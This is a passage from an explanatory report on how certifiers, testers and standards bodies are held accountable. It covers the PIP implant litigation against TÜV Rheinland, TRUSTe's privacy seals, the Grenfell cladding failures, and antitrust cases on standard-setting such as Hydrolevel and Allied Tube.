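| Did TÜV Rheinland fail in its duties? | Yes, final since May 2023 | No |
| Was there a warning it should have acted on? | Yes, in the gel purchases | Courts held that it could not have detected the fraud |
| Result for the women | Thousands of awards, many still provisional | More than 240 dismissals |

French and German courts applied the same EU ruling to the same audits. French judges relied heavily on purchase records and interviews from the French criminal investigation, and German courts may have seen less of that evidence or given it less weight. Either way, the courts disagreed mainly about what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed.

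### Was the French finding fair?

TÜV Rheinland said that international standards for auditors called for periodic checks by sampling, and that it had followed them. To match gel purchases to production, it said, auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, some from the same supplier, and then allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. It argued that no court could expect this unless something already looked wrong. The company said there had been little outward sign of a problem, citing a report by the French authorities that put PIP's rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 at about 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers, with a rise only at the end of 2009.

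The argument about complexity would be convincing if the purchases had been 10% too low, but in 2004 they were zero. Old stock might partly explain this, but an auditor who saw that figure had good reason to ask about it. The appeal to auditing standards resembles the tug owner's defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, and it also failed.

The rupture rates are a better point, because they suggest that nothing outside PIP's own books would have prompted a closer look. But if the books can contain a warning, a certifier with no general duty to open them might seem safer not looking. TÜV Rheinland could not easily have avoided the purchasing department, though, because PIP's purchasing procedures were part of the quality system it had agreed to check.

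Christelle Coslin, a lawyer for TÜV Rheinland, complained that PIP, which committed the deception, was missing from the case. The criminal courts found that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland as well as the women. TÜV Rheinland could still be found at fault, because a company can be both deceived and careless, and part of a certifier's job is to catch deception.

### Who has been paid

The French awards have grown as experts assess individual women. In February 2023 an appeal court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)). Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports a ruling in favour of 605 of 1,319 claimants. The total works out at about €16,500 each. Most of the women in the case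 were from Britain. These are the sums courts ordered, and the women may not have kept all of the money, given the repayments that followed the 2015 ruling.

A woman can claim even if her implant has not ruptured. In a related decision, the Cour de cassation recognised harm to women with no symptoms, who had to live with uncertainty and a higher risk of complications.

The date from which TÜV Rheinland should be held responsible is harder to settle. The Aix court had held it responsible for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the court itself thought the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon. It is hard to see how a careless audit in late 2004 could have caused anyone to receive an implant in 2003, though an earlier discovery would at least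 have led to an earlier warning. The Paris court had limited TÜV Rheinland's responsibility to the period from September 2006, and the Cour de cassation overturned that too.

The principle now looks settled in France. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, cite two further Cour de cassation rulings from 2024 under which the certifier can be liable for inspections it should have made but didn't.

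German victims could not claim on PIP's insurance either, because it covered only women treated in France. The EU court accepted that restriction in 2020 (DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*). A woman treated in Germany could therefore face an insolvent manufacturer, an insurer that did not have to pay and a certifier that, according to German courts, had done nothing wrong.

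### A seal for websites

TRUSTe certified that websites met its privacy standards. It began as a non-profit and sold several seals that sites could display to reassure visitors. eWeek described a conflict of interest, because TRUSTe's income came from the companies it certified, and said TRUSTe had long had a reputation for weak enforcement.

In 2006 Benjamin Edelman, an economist who studied online fraud, tested whether sites with the TRUSTe seal were safer than others. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he looked up more than 500,000 popular websites from an internet provider's list in SiteAdvisor, which rated sites largely through automated tests. SiteAdvisor's software downloaded files to look for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into forms to see whether spam followed. *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*, by Livingston and Datamation, reports the figures, including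 those for BBBOnline, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Number expected at the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sites in the study | about 515,000 | 2.5% | |
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 5.4% (about 47 sites) | 22 |
| With a BBBOnline privacy seal | 284 | 1.1% (3 sites) | 7 |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the average site. Of the sites with the seal, 47 were untrustworthy, compared with 22 expected at the average rate, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The good result for BBBOnline is less certain, because a random sample of 284 sites would contain three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time.

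### Why bad sites buy seals

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be those most likely to claim on it. A famous retailer gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, but an unknown site that plans to send spam gains much more because visitors would otherwise be wary. If the certifier checks very little, the seal costs both sites about the same, so the dishonest site has the stronger reason to buy it.

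Strict checking reverses this, because an honest site passes easily while a dishonest one has to give up the practices that make it money or risk a refusal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman therefore attributes BBBOnline's better record to its somewhat stricter requirements. He also suspects that certifiers were beholden to the sites that paid them, because they might lose a dubious site's renewal fee if they pressed it to improve.

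TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking. But a site could satisfy TRUSTe by rewording its privacy policy, and a certifier can demand many small changes and still certify unsafe sites.

There are better objections to the study. SiteAdvisor looked for spyware and spam, whereas a privacy seal mostly concerned what a site disclosed about its use of personal data, so a site could honour its privacy policy and still fail Edelman's test. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. And sites that buy seals are mostly businesses that collect data, while many sites in the wider sample had no way of misusing anyone's data. Edelman checked this by comparing TRUSTe's clients only with other complex commercial sites,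 and the difference remained. The study still cannot distinguish sites that were already bad when they bought a seal from sites that behaved worse once they had one. It also doesn't suggest that most sealed sites were bad, since almost 95% passed.

It is unclear whether adverse selection played any part in the PIP case. PIP chose its own certifier, as AI developers often choose their outside evaluators, but there is no evidence that it chose TÜV Rheinland for being lax. PIP became a customer in 1997, five years before the fraud began.

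### The skipped reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against TRUSTe in November 2014. TRUSTe had told the public that it reviewed every certified site each year, but the FTC alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a commercial company in 2008. TRUSTe settled, paid $200,000 and agreed not to make such false claims again.

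The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review. BBBOnline's cheapest seal had cost $225 a year in 2006, so a certifier that charged similar prices and skipped reviews might still have profited. The publicity probably hurt TRUSTe more than the payment did, because its business depended on its reputation for checking websites.

Edelman's findings point to a weakness in what TRUSTe looked for when it did review a site. The lapses the FTC alleged do not explain his results, because they began in the year he published and most came later.

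### Damages or deception

The FTC had a much easier case to prove than Schmitt did. Under American law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. TRUSTe had promised yearly reviews, and its own files would show whether it had carried them out. The FTC did not have to prove that any visitor had relied on the seal or that any site had misused data.

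The women with PIP implants had to show that TÜV Rheinland had been careless and that this had led to their injuries. In France they also had to produce documents proving which implant they had, and thousands could not. The final ruling that TÜV Rheinland was at fault came 13 years after the fraud was discovered. Those who won did receive money, whereas visitors to TRUSTe's certified sites got nothing from the settlement, and it would have been difficult to work out what any of them had lost.

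Deception law also covers only the certifier's own claims. If TRUSTe had promised a review every ten years and kept the promise, the FTC would have had little basis for a complaint, however useless the seal. TÜV Rheinland says, correctly, that it certified PIP's quality system and never tested the implants. Many patients may have assumed that someone had tested them, but they would have got that impression from the CE mark, whose meaning EU law had fixed. A certifier worried about being accused of deception can promise less, in small print that few people read. A duty of care is harder to escape this way, which is a good reason to have both that duty and deception law.

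### The procedure or the certifier

One way to divide the blame is to ask whether a competent certifier, following the required procedure in full, would have found the problem. If so, the real certifier is at fault. If not, the fault lies mainly with the procedure and whoever wrote it.

TRUSTe's missed reviews are an easy case, because no procedure works if nobody carries it out. The PIP case is more mixed. In 2003, a careful auditor who gave notice of each visit and read the documents might well have found nothing, since the clearest sign of fraud did not yet exist. The weakness then was the directive, which let a manufacturer prepare for every inspection. From November 2004, the existing procedure led auditors to records that showed the problem, and the French courts were right to blame TÜV Rheinland for missing it.

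The division is less clear when a certifier could have done more than the minimum. TÜV Rheinland had the power to inspect PIP unannounced but, on the evidence in the French case, did not use it. This restraint is understandable in a competitive market. Unless a rule requires every certifier to make unannounced visits, one that does so might lose business to rivals that give notice, much as a pool company would have lost sales by refusing to recommend its diving boards.

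The EU adopted such a rule after the scandal, and its current medical device regulation requires unannounced inspections. The European Commission now wants to abolish most of them. In July 2026 the notified bodies objected in an open letter, and the TÜV-Verband, the German association of inspection companies, warned in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that many defects would be discovered only after a suspicion arose or someone was hurt. The association's members sell inspections, and it also complains in the statement of a threat to the notified bodies' finances. Even so, the warning fits what happened at PIP, where 13 announced visits found nothing and a two-day inspection by the authorities uncovered the fraud. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and the TÜV-Verband said the committee had missed a chance to make patients safer.

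## Grenfell Tower: fire tests and guidance that let dangerous cladding through

PIP deceived one certifier about one product, but at Grenfell Tower in west London, official guidance, laboratory tests, product certificates, a design team and the council's inspectors all failed to stop the use of dangerous cladding.

The fire began shortly before 1 a.m. on 14 June 2017 in the kitchen of Flat 16, and killed 72 people, 18 of them children. Grenfell was a concrete tower, so a kitchen fire should have stayed inside the flat. But a refurbishment finished in 2016 had covered the concrete with foam insulation and outer panels, known as cladding. The flames reached the cladding and engulfed almost the whole building within a few hours.

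The Reynobond 55 PE panels consisted of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in 2019 that the panels were the main reason the fire spread. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) explains how they came to be used on the tower.

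### A short rule and a long guide

The binding rule in England requires only that a building's external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", having regard to its height, use and position. A 1985 reform cut the building regulations from 306 pages to 25 by moving the technical detail into guidance called Approved Documents. Nobody had to follow Approved Document B, which deals with fire, but a builder accused of breaking the regulations could use compliance with it as evidence in their favour.

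The reformers wanted designers to be free to use new materials and methods, but many people in the industry treated the guidance as law. The reform also made it seem less urgent to keep the fire tests up to date, because a manufacturer whose product failed a test could look for another way to show that a building was safe. In 1986, 31 years before the fire, the veteran fire researcher H. L. Malhotra wrote that the new approach shifted responsibility onto designers and contractors, and that its consequences might take "another 2 or 3 decades" to appear.

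For a building over 18 metres tall, Approved Document B offered two main routes to compliance. Under the first, the wall's insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", which ruled out most plastic foams, while the outer surface only had to reach a grade called Class 0.

A product could earn Class 0 through two small laboratory tests. In one, a strip of material about 90 centimetres long stands next to a hot panel for ten minutes while the tester measures how far flames travel along it. This test grew out of wartime experiments on wallboard and incendiary bombs. In the other, the tester puts a sample 22.5 centimetres square in a small furnace and measures how much heat it adds. Both tests give some indication of how a surface behaves early in a fire, but much less of what happens once the fire gets behind it. A product with a combustible core and a non-combustible skin, such as Reynobond,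 could therefore do well.

The second route was to test a whole wall at large scale, using a method called BS 8414. The laboratory builds a wall more than eight metres high, with insulation, cladding and fixings, and lights a large stack of wood in an opening at the bottom to imitate a fire bursting out of a window. The pass criteria come from a separate guide, BR 135. Timing starts when the temperature 2.5 metres above the opening has been at least 200°C above its starting level for 30 seconds. The wall fails if, within the next 15 minutes, the temperature 5 metres above the opening is more than 600°C above its starting level for at least 30 seconds.

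This test is much more realistic, but a pass applies only to the wall that the laboratory built. A different panel, or a barrier in a different place, can change the result.

The wall at Grenfell did not meet the guidance by either route, because its insulation was combustible and nobody had tested its combination of materials at large scale. After the disaster, the government commissioned a BS 8414 test of similar panels and foam. The laboratory had to put the fire out less than nine minutes into the test.

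### How the manufacturers got their results

Few architects can interpret fire tests, so they often rely on certificates. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) has issued these since 1967, and manufacturers pay for them. The BBA was meant to give building professionals an independent assessment of new products they could not easily judge.

Arconic made Reynobond and sold it as flat panels. A fabricator either prepared them to be riveted flat to a frame or folded them into shallow trays, called cassettes, that hung on hidden rails. Arconic had test results from 2005 showing that cassettes, the type used at Grenfell, behaved far worse in a fire than riveted panels. It gave the BBA the better results for the riveted version, and in 2008 the BBA issued a certificate stating that the product "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", without distinguishing between the two versions.

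The inquiry concluded that Arconic deliberately hid the danger from the market until after the fire, and that it set out to exploit countries with weak rules, including the UK. Arconic rejects this, saying the product was safe to use and legal to sell, and that it did not mislead any certifier, customer or member of the public. Even if the product was safe in some uses, buyers could not have known which ones without the cassette results.

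Celotex made most of the insulation, a foam called RS5000. A wall containing it failed a large-scale test in early 2014. Celotex added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical points for a second test that May, and the wall passed. The test report left out the boards, and so did the advertising, which described RS5000 as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres. A former Celotex product manager agreed at the hearings that this had been a fraud on the market.

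Celotex replied that the wall it advertised, without the extra boards, met the criteria in a later independent test. But that wall was clad in non-combustible cement-based panels, so neither test supported using the foam behind polyethylene. Celotex warned in its literature that the result covered only the components tested and that the designer had to consider any changes. An attentive architect should have noticed the warning, although the headline claim encouraged a less careful reading.

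Kingspan supplied only a small part of the insulation at Grenfell, but the inquiry held it largely responsible for creating the market that Celotex wanted to enter. In 2005, a wall that included Kingspan's K15 foam passed a large-scale test, and the company then sold K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general. It later changed the foam, and the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008, but Kingspan used the 2005 result to keep selling it. The company has acknowledged "wholly unacceptable" failings in part of its UK business. It also points out that the inquiry did not find that these failings caused the fire.

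Moore-Bick and colleagues accused these manufacturers of systematic dishonesty. Campbell, a law professor, reports that Grenfell United, a group of survivors and bereaved families, has described many of the companies as "little better than crooks and killers".

### The testers and certifiers

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, ran the large-scale tests for Celotex and Kingspan. The inquiry found that BRE staff were complicit in Celotex's misleading test, and that much of BRE's work on external walls since 1991 had lacked scientific rigour. BRE argued at the hearings that Celotex had deceived it too, but its staff had overseen the test, and the boards were part of the test wall.

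The BBA has a stronger claim to be a victim, since Arconic withheld the cassette results, and the BBA has said so. The inquiry accepted that Arconic deceived it, but also blamed the BBA's incompetence and its habit of accommodating customers. Like TÜV Rheinland, the BBA was careless as well as deceived, because it asked Arconic for information and then failed to insist on getting it.

LABC, which represents council building inspectors, issued a certificate in 2009 that wrongly described K15 as a material of limited combustibility. The National House Building Council, a large private provider of building inspections, knew that builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings against the guidance, but was unwilling to upset its customers by exposing how common this was. The UK Accreditation Service, which is supposed to oversee the organisations that test and certify products, did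 not always follow up the failings it found.

### Warnings to the government

The government knew about the danger long before the manufacturers began hiding their test results. In 1991 fire spread up the cladding of Knowsley Heights, a tower block near Liverpool. In 1999 a committee of MPs said the government should not wait for a fatal fire before acting, and recommended replacing Class 0 in the guidance with large-scale testing. The government did not follow through on this recommendation.

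In 2001 the government commissioned a large-scale test of aluminium panels with polyethylene cores, the same type later used at Grenfell, and they burned violently. Officials did not publish the results, find out how many buildings had such panels or warn the industry. After a fire killed six people at Lakanal House, another London tower block, in 2009, a coroner called in 2013 for a review of Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety in buildings. The housing department had not completed one by the time of the Grenfell fire in 2017. According to the Grenfell inquiry, the department was well aware of the risks by 2016, but the government's drive to cut regulation had led it to delay or ignore even matters of life and death.

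Class 0 was thus a known defect in a shared standard, much like the diving boards that NSPI kept approving after Stone's report, but here the state wrote the standard. Manufacturers could exploit Class 0 only because the government had left it in place, but that does not excuse those who concealed test results from people trying to choose safe products.

### Everyone relied on someone else

At Grenfell, the architect was Studio E, the main contractor was Rydon, the cladding subcontractor was Harley and the fire engineer was Exova. The council's building control department had to approve the work. The inquiry found that each of them thought somebody else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. Harley relied on the other firms and on building control. Exova wrote in a draft fire strategy that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread up the outside, and promised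 to confirm this in a later version, which it never produced.

The approvals had the same weakness, and nobody involved had asked whether this wall, on this 24-storey building, would burn. Building control could accept a panel because it had a BBA certificate, and the BBA had relied on test results chosen by Arconic. Arconic could say, with some truth, that its panel met the official classification and that designers decided where to use it. The department that wrote the classification could say, also with some truth, that whoever designed a building was responsible for complying with the regulations.

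A long list of approvals can provide little more protection than a single one. If five independent checks each missed a serious danger one time in ten, all five would miss it only one time in 100,000. But if the last four checkers trusted the first, like the ten firms that shared one test, all five would miss it one time in ten. The extra approvals may even do harm, because each makes the next person more confident that checking is unnecessary.

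Professionals can reasonably rely on others. No architect can fire-test a wall for every project, which is why product certificates exist. But the professionals at Grenfell could have spotted a problem without secret test data, because Approved Document B required either insulation of limited combustibility or a test of the complete wall, and they had neither. The inquiry concluded that none of those who designed the wall or chose its materials had acted as a reasonably competent person in their position would. It saw no evidence that those who made decisions to save money knew how dangerous the results could be.

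### Settlements, prosecutions and reforms

| Type of accountability | What has happened | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims by residents and bereaved families | Settlement of about £150 million for some 900 people, April 2023 | Over, without a trial |
| Claims by firefighters | Settlement of about £20 million for 114 people, 2024 | Over, without a trial |
| Criminal investigation | Police sent files to prosecutors, September 2026 | No reported charges; decisions due before 14 June 2027 |
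| Single construction regulator | The Building Safety Regulator became a separate body, January 2026 | Government still has to pass a law |
| Product testing and certification | Government proposed licences for testers and certifiers, February 2026 | Government still has to pass a law |
| Approved Document B | Consultation closed, July 2026 | Regulator's recommendations expected by March 2027 |

The two settlements average roughly £170,000 per person, though individual payments varied. A large group of companies and public bodies paid them, and no court decided who was at fault. Survivors and families had also tried, in Pennsylvania, to sue Arconic and Whirlpool, the company behind the fridge-freezer in Flat 16. A judge dismissed that case in 2020 because he considered England the proper place for it.

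Police have asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges, which could include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that the files cover 54 people and 20 organisations, including the housing ministry and the council. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility to make prosecution difficult. The passing of responsibility from one party to another that made the building unsafe may therefore also make it harder to convict anyone.

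After the Grenfell fire, the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new tall residential buildings in 2018. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a new regulator and allowed people to sue manufacturers if a defective or misleadingly marketed cladding product had made their home unfit to live in.

Repairs to existing buildings have been slow. By the end of July 2026, work was complete on 1,833 of the 4,697 buildings with unsafe cladding that officials were monitoring, according to the summary of the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). Officials estimate that those 4,697 are 64% to 81% of the buildings that will need to join the repair programmes, so work is complete on between a quarter and a third of the estimated total. A bill to speed up repairs was before a committee of MPs in November, and *Will the government's new remediation bill actually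 work?* (Apps, 2026) describes their questioning of witnesses. The bill includes criminal penalties for people who obstruct repairs, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*.

### Who should check the products

The inquiry made 58 recommendations in its final report. The most ambitious was to put the scattered functions of construction regulation under one regulator. That regulator would also assess products and issue certificates itself, so that manufacturers would no longer depend on certifiers that needed their business.

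The government accepted the single regulator in principle but refused to let it test or certify products. Its formal response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), argued that this would create "a new conflict of interest within the regulator". The argument has some merit, since a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel might be reluctant to investigate its own mistake. But the government's alternative, licensing certifiers, leaves the old conflict in place because manufacturers would still choose and pay them. Licensing would give the regulator more power over bad certifiers, but it would not by itself make supervision rigorous. The UK Accreditation Service was already supervising certifiers at the time of Grenfell.

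Another recommendation more directly addresses what Arconic and Kingspan did. It would require manufacturers to give the regulator a product's full testing history, including failures, and require certificates to include all the test results behind them. The government accepts the aim and says the regulator must be able to demand such information. The construction section of the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists this reform as in progress, with legislation to follow "when Parliamentary time allows".

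The inquiry also recommended that every section of Approved Document B warn readers that following the guidance may not be enough to comply with the law. It called for new test methods for external walls, and for caution about BS 9414, a standard for applying one wall's test result to a different wall. All of this remains unfinished. By September 2026 the government had completed 30 of 61 recommendations, a total that includes three left over from the inquiry's first report, but only 9 of the 28 on construction. It expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029.

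### The inquiry's powers and limits

The inquiry could examine anyone whose decisions had contributed to the disaster, without having to establish a duty of care as someone suing for negligence must. It heard evidence and statements over 312 days. It could follow the history of Class 0 through three decades of government, even though a court might never have held ministers liable for leaving a poor classification in the guidance. It also examined Kingspan in detail, whereas a trial about the deaths might have spent little time on the company because its foam played such a small part in the fire.

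The residents and families settled five months after the inquiry's hearings ended. The evidence probably strengthened their position, but because they settled, it would not be tested in a civil trial. Without the inquiry, many of the documents might have stayed private.

Early in 2020 the hearings stopped for about five weeks while the inquiry obtained an undertaking from the Attorney General that prosecutors would not use witnesses' evidence against them. This made it easier for witnesses to speak frankly, but it means a witness's admission cannot help to convict that witness. Prosecutors can still use company emails and test records. Some Arconic employees in France refused to attend, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence for foreign proceedings, and the inquiry could not compel them.

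The Inquiries Act 2005 also bars an inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, so Moore-Bick and colleagues could find that companies had been dishonest but not that they had committed fraud. With some exceptions, they did not try to divide the blame either. They also had to be fair, so they sent warning letters to 247 people and organisations. This took most of a year and led them to change some of their criticisms.

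The inquiry took seven years, and the police waited for its final report before completing their files. If prosecutors use all the time they have allowed themselves, the families will have waited ten years to learn whether anyone will stand trial. The government apologised in February 2025 and accepted every finding, but it did not have to accept the recommendations, and it rejected what the inquiry proposed on product certification.

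## Boiler codes, car exhausts and AI slowdown talks: standards under competition law

The manufacturers at Grenfell exploited a standard that the government had written. Companies can also gain influence in the body that writes a standard and use that influence against a competitor, or agree with their competitors that none of them will do more than the minimum. Competition law covers both. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A business or customer that loses money because of a breach can sue without proving a duty of care and can claim three times the loss (treble damages).

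### The boiler letter

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court described how one company used a safety code against a rival. A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or even explode, so it needs a low-water fuel cutoff. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the American market for decades with a cutoff based on a floating bulb. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling one that used a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so the level can briefly dip below the probe even when the boiler has plenty of water. Hydrolevel therefore included a time delay to avoid shutting off the fuel needlessly.

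The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body with over 90,000 members, wrote the boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required the fuel to be cut off when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the boiler's gauge. Volunteers, many from industry, answered the public's questions about the code's meaning. John James, a vice president of M&M, was vice chairman of the subcommittee responsible for fuel cutoffs.

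In early 1971 an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel. James and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president signed it. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, as chairman, and he wrote the reply. He called it "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on the society's stationery.

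The reply said that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was poor engineering, because a probe fitted high enough would stop the fuel in time even with a delay. But M&M's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays. But in the same letter it confirmed the intent of its original reply and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. In 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter, and commended him for acting in a "forthright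 manner". His role came out the next year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit for salvage value.

### Why the society was liable

ASME had a sympathetic defence. It had not planned the scheme or made any money from it, and Hardin and James had been helping M&M. The Supreme Court still held it liable, by six votes to three, on the basis of apparent authority. Under this rule, an organisation that leads outsiders to believe somebody speaks for it is liable for what that person says in its name, even if the person is secretly working for someone else. Hardin's letter did damage only because people trusted ASME on boiler safety. A gas company that received it could see ASME's letterhead but could not know that Hardin had met with M&M.

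ASME proposed two narrower rules, under which it would be liable only if it had approved the misconduct or if its volunteers had intended to benefit it. The trial judge had given the jury those rules, and the jury had still found against ASME. Chief Justice Burger would have upheld the verdict on that basis, but the majority rejected both rules. It reasoned that if liability depended on approval, ASME could escape it "by ensuring that it remained ignorant" of what its volunteers did.

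Under apparent authority, a body is liable for its volunteers whether or not it supervises them, so it can't reduce that liability by supervising them less. This avoids a problem that arose with both the advertising framework and the swimming pool standard, where the organizations responsible might have been legally safer if they had supervised or investigated less. ASME seems to have responded as the Court hoped. It began publishing its answers to written questions about the code, and the closer scrutiny revealed some answers that needed correcting.

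Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the result unfair. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had led to a judgment of about $7.5 million, more than half its annual budget. M&M and Hardin's employer, which stood to gain, had settled for $725,000 and $75,000 respectively. An appeal court had already ordered the damages recalculated because they were excessive, but Powell was right that trebling them is harsh on a non-profit body that gained nothing. He was less convincing when he doubted that such bodies could prevent this kind of fraud, since a rule against people answering their own questions would have stopped it.

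*Hydrolevel* does not make every mistaken standard illegal. The Court noted that the case did not involve a good-faith reading of the code that had reasonable support on health or safety grounds.

### Packing the vote

In the next important case, the companies had obeyed the standard setter's rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities copy into law. In 1980 the code allowed electricians to run wires through steel tubing, called conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding its product, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

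According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The companies spent over $100,000 on fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, then without them it would have passed by 390 to 164.

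The association's board let the result stand because the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which trebling would raise to $11.4 million.

Allied Tube argued that it had been lobbying. The *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case about railways and truckers, gives American companies immunity when they jointly ask the government for a law that hurts their competitors. Allied Tube said that influencing the code was a way of influencing the many governments that copied it. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the association was not a legislature, because it was not accountable to the public and some of its voters had a financial interest in the outcome. The steel companies could lobby governments directly or present evidence to the association, but they could not fill the meeting with their own voters.

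The jury also found that Allied Tube genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe. Concern that it might give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires had a scientific basis. The association later approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys, and then for all buildings. Allied Tube's concern about safety did not protect it, because it had corrupted the procedure for deciding what was safe.

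### When rivals agree to do less

Hydrolevel and Indian Head each knew they had lost sales and had a strong reason to sue. But if every company in an industry agrees to do less, no competitor is excluded, and the harm falls on customers and the public, who may never learn what they could have had.

In the American precedent, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They had shared their patents on such devices free of charge, so no company could gain an advantage by inventing a better one. The government said they had also agreed to install controls only on the same dates. In 1964 the companies told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved four devices made by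 outside suppliers, the carmakers found that they could meet the requirement a year earlier.

The case ended that October in a settlement, without a trial or an admission of guilt. The carmakers agreed to license their existing patents to others without charge and not to conspire to delay pollution controls. The settlement did not compensate people who had breathed the smog.

The European Commission dealt with a similar agreement in July 2021. Diesel cars produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue generally cleans the exhaust better, but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed this technology at regular technical meetings. They agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and reached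 a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use on average. Each company could then be confident that the others would not try to sell a much cleaner car.

The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on this. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of €875 million. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million. The companies admitted taking part and settled. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, with no price fixing or market division.

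| Case | What the companies did | Who lost most directly | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Hydrolevel* | Used a code letter to discredit a rival's device | A competitor | Standard setter liable |
| *Allied Tube* | Packed a vote to keep out plastic conduit | A competitor | Manufacturer liable |
| US smog case | Allegedly delayed pollution controls together | The public | Settlement, no admission |
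| EU exhaust case | Agreed not to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum | Car buyers and the public | €875 million in fines |

The Commission told the German carmakers that they could lawfully standardise the opening through which drivers pour AdBlue, discuss the liquid's quality and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose. These steps made the technology easier to use and left each company free to build a cleaner car. The Commission objected to the agreement on tank sizes because it turned a legal minimum into a maximum.

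### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress softened the *Hydrolevel* rule in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The Act requires courts to judge a standards body's work under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against the harm, rather than condemning it automatically as they would a price-fixing agreement. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting work on a standard owes only actual damages, not treble damages. Without trebling, ASME's original judgment would have been about $2.5 million. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may have to pay the body's legal fees.

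To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and work by consensus. The Act expressly excludes participating companies from its protection, so Allied Tube would still face treble damages today. It also does not cover agreements to fix prices or divide markets, or exchanges of cost or price information that the standard does not need. Public enforcers can still sue, and the Act gives no protection against negligence claims like those over swimming pools and blood.

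Rival companies that only talk to each other about safety would not qualify. They would have to set up an organisation that also gave other interests a real say, and even then the Act would protect the organisation but not the companies.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

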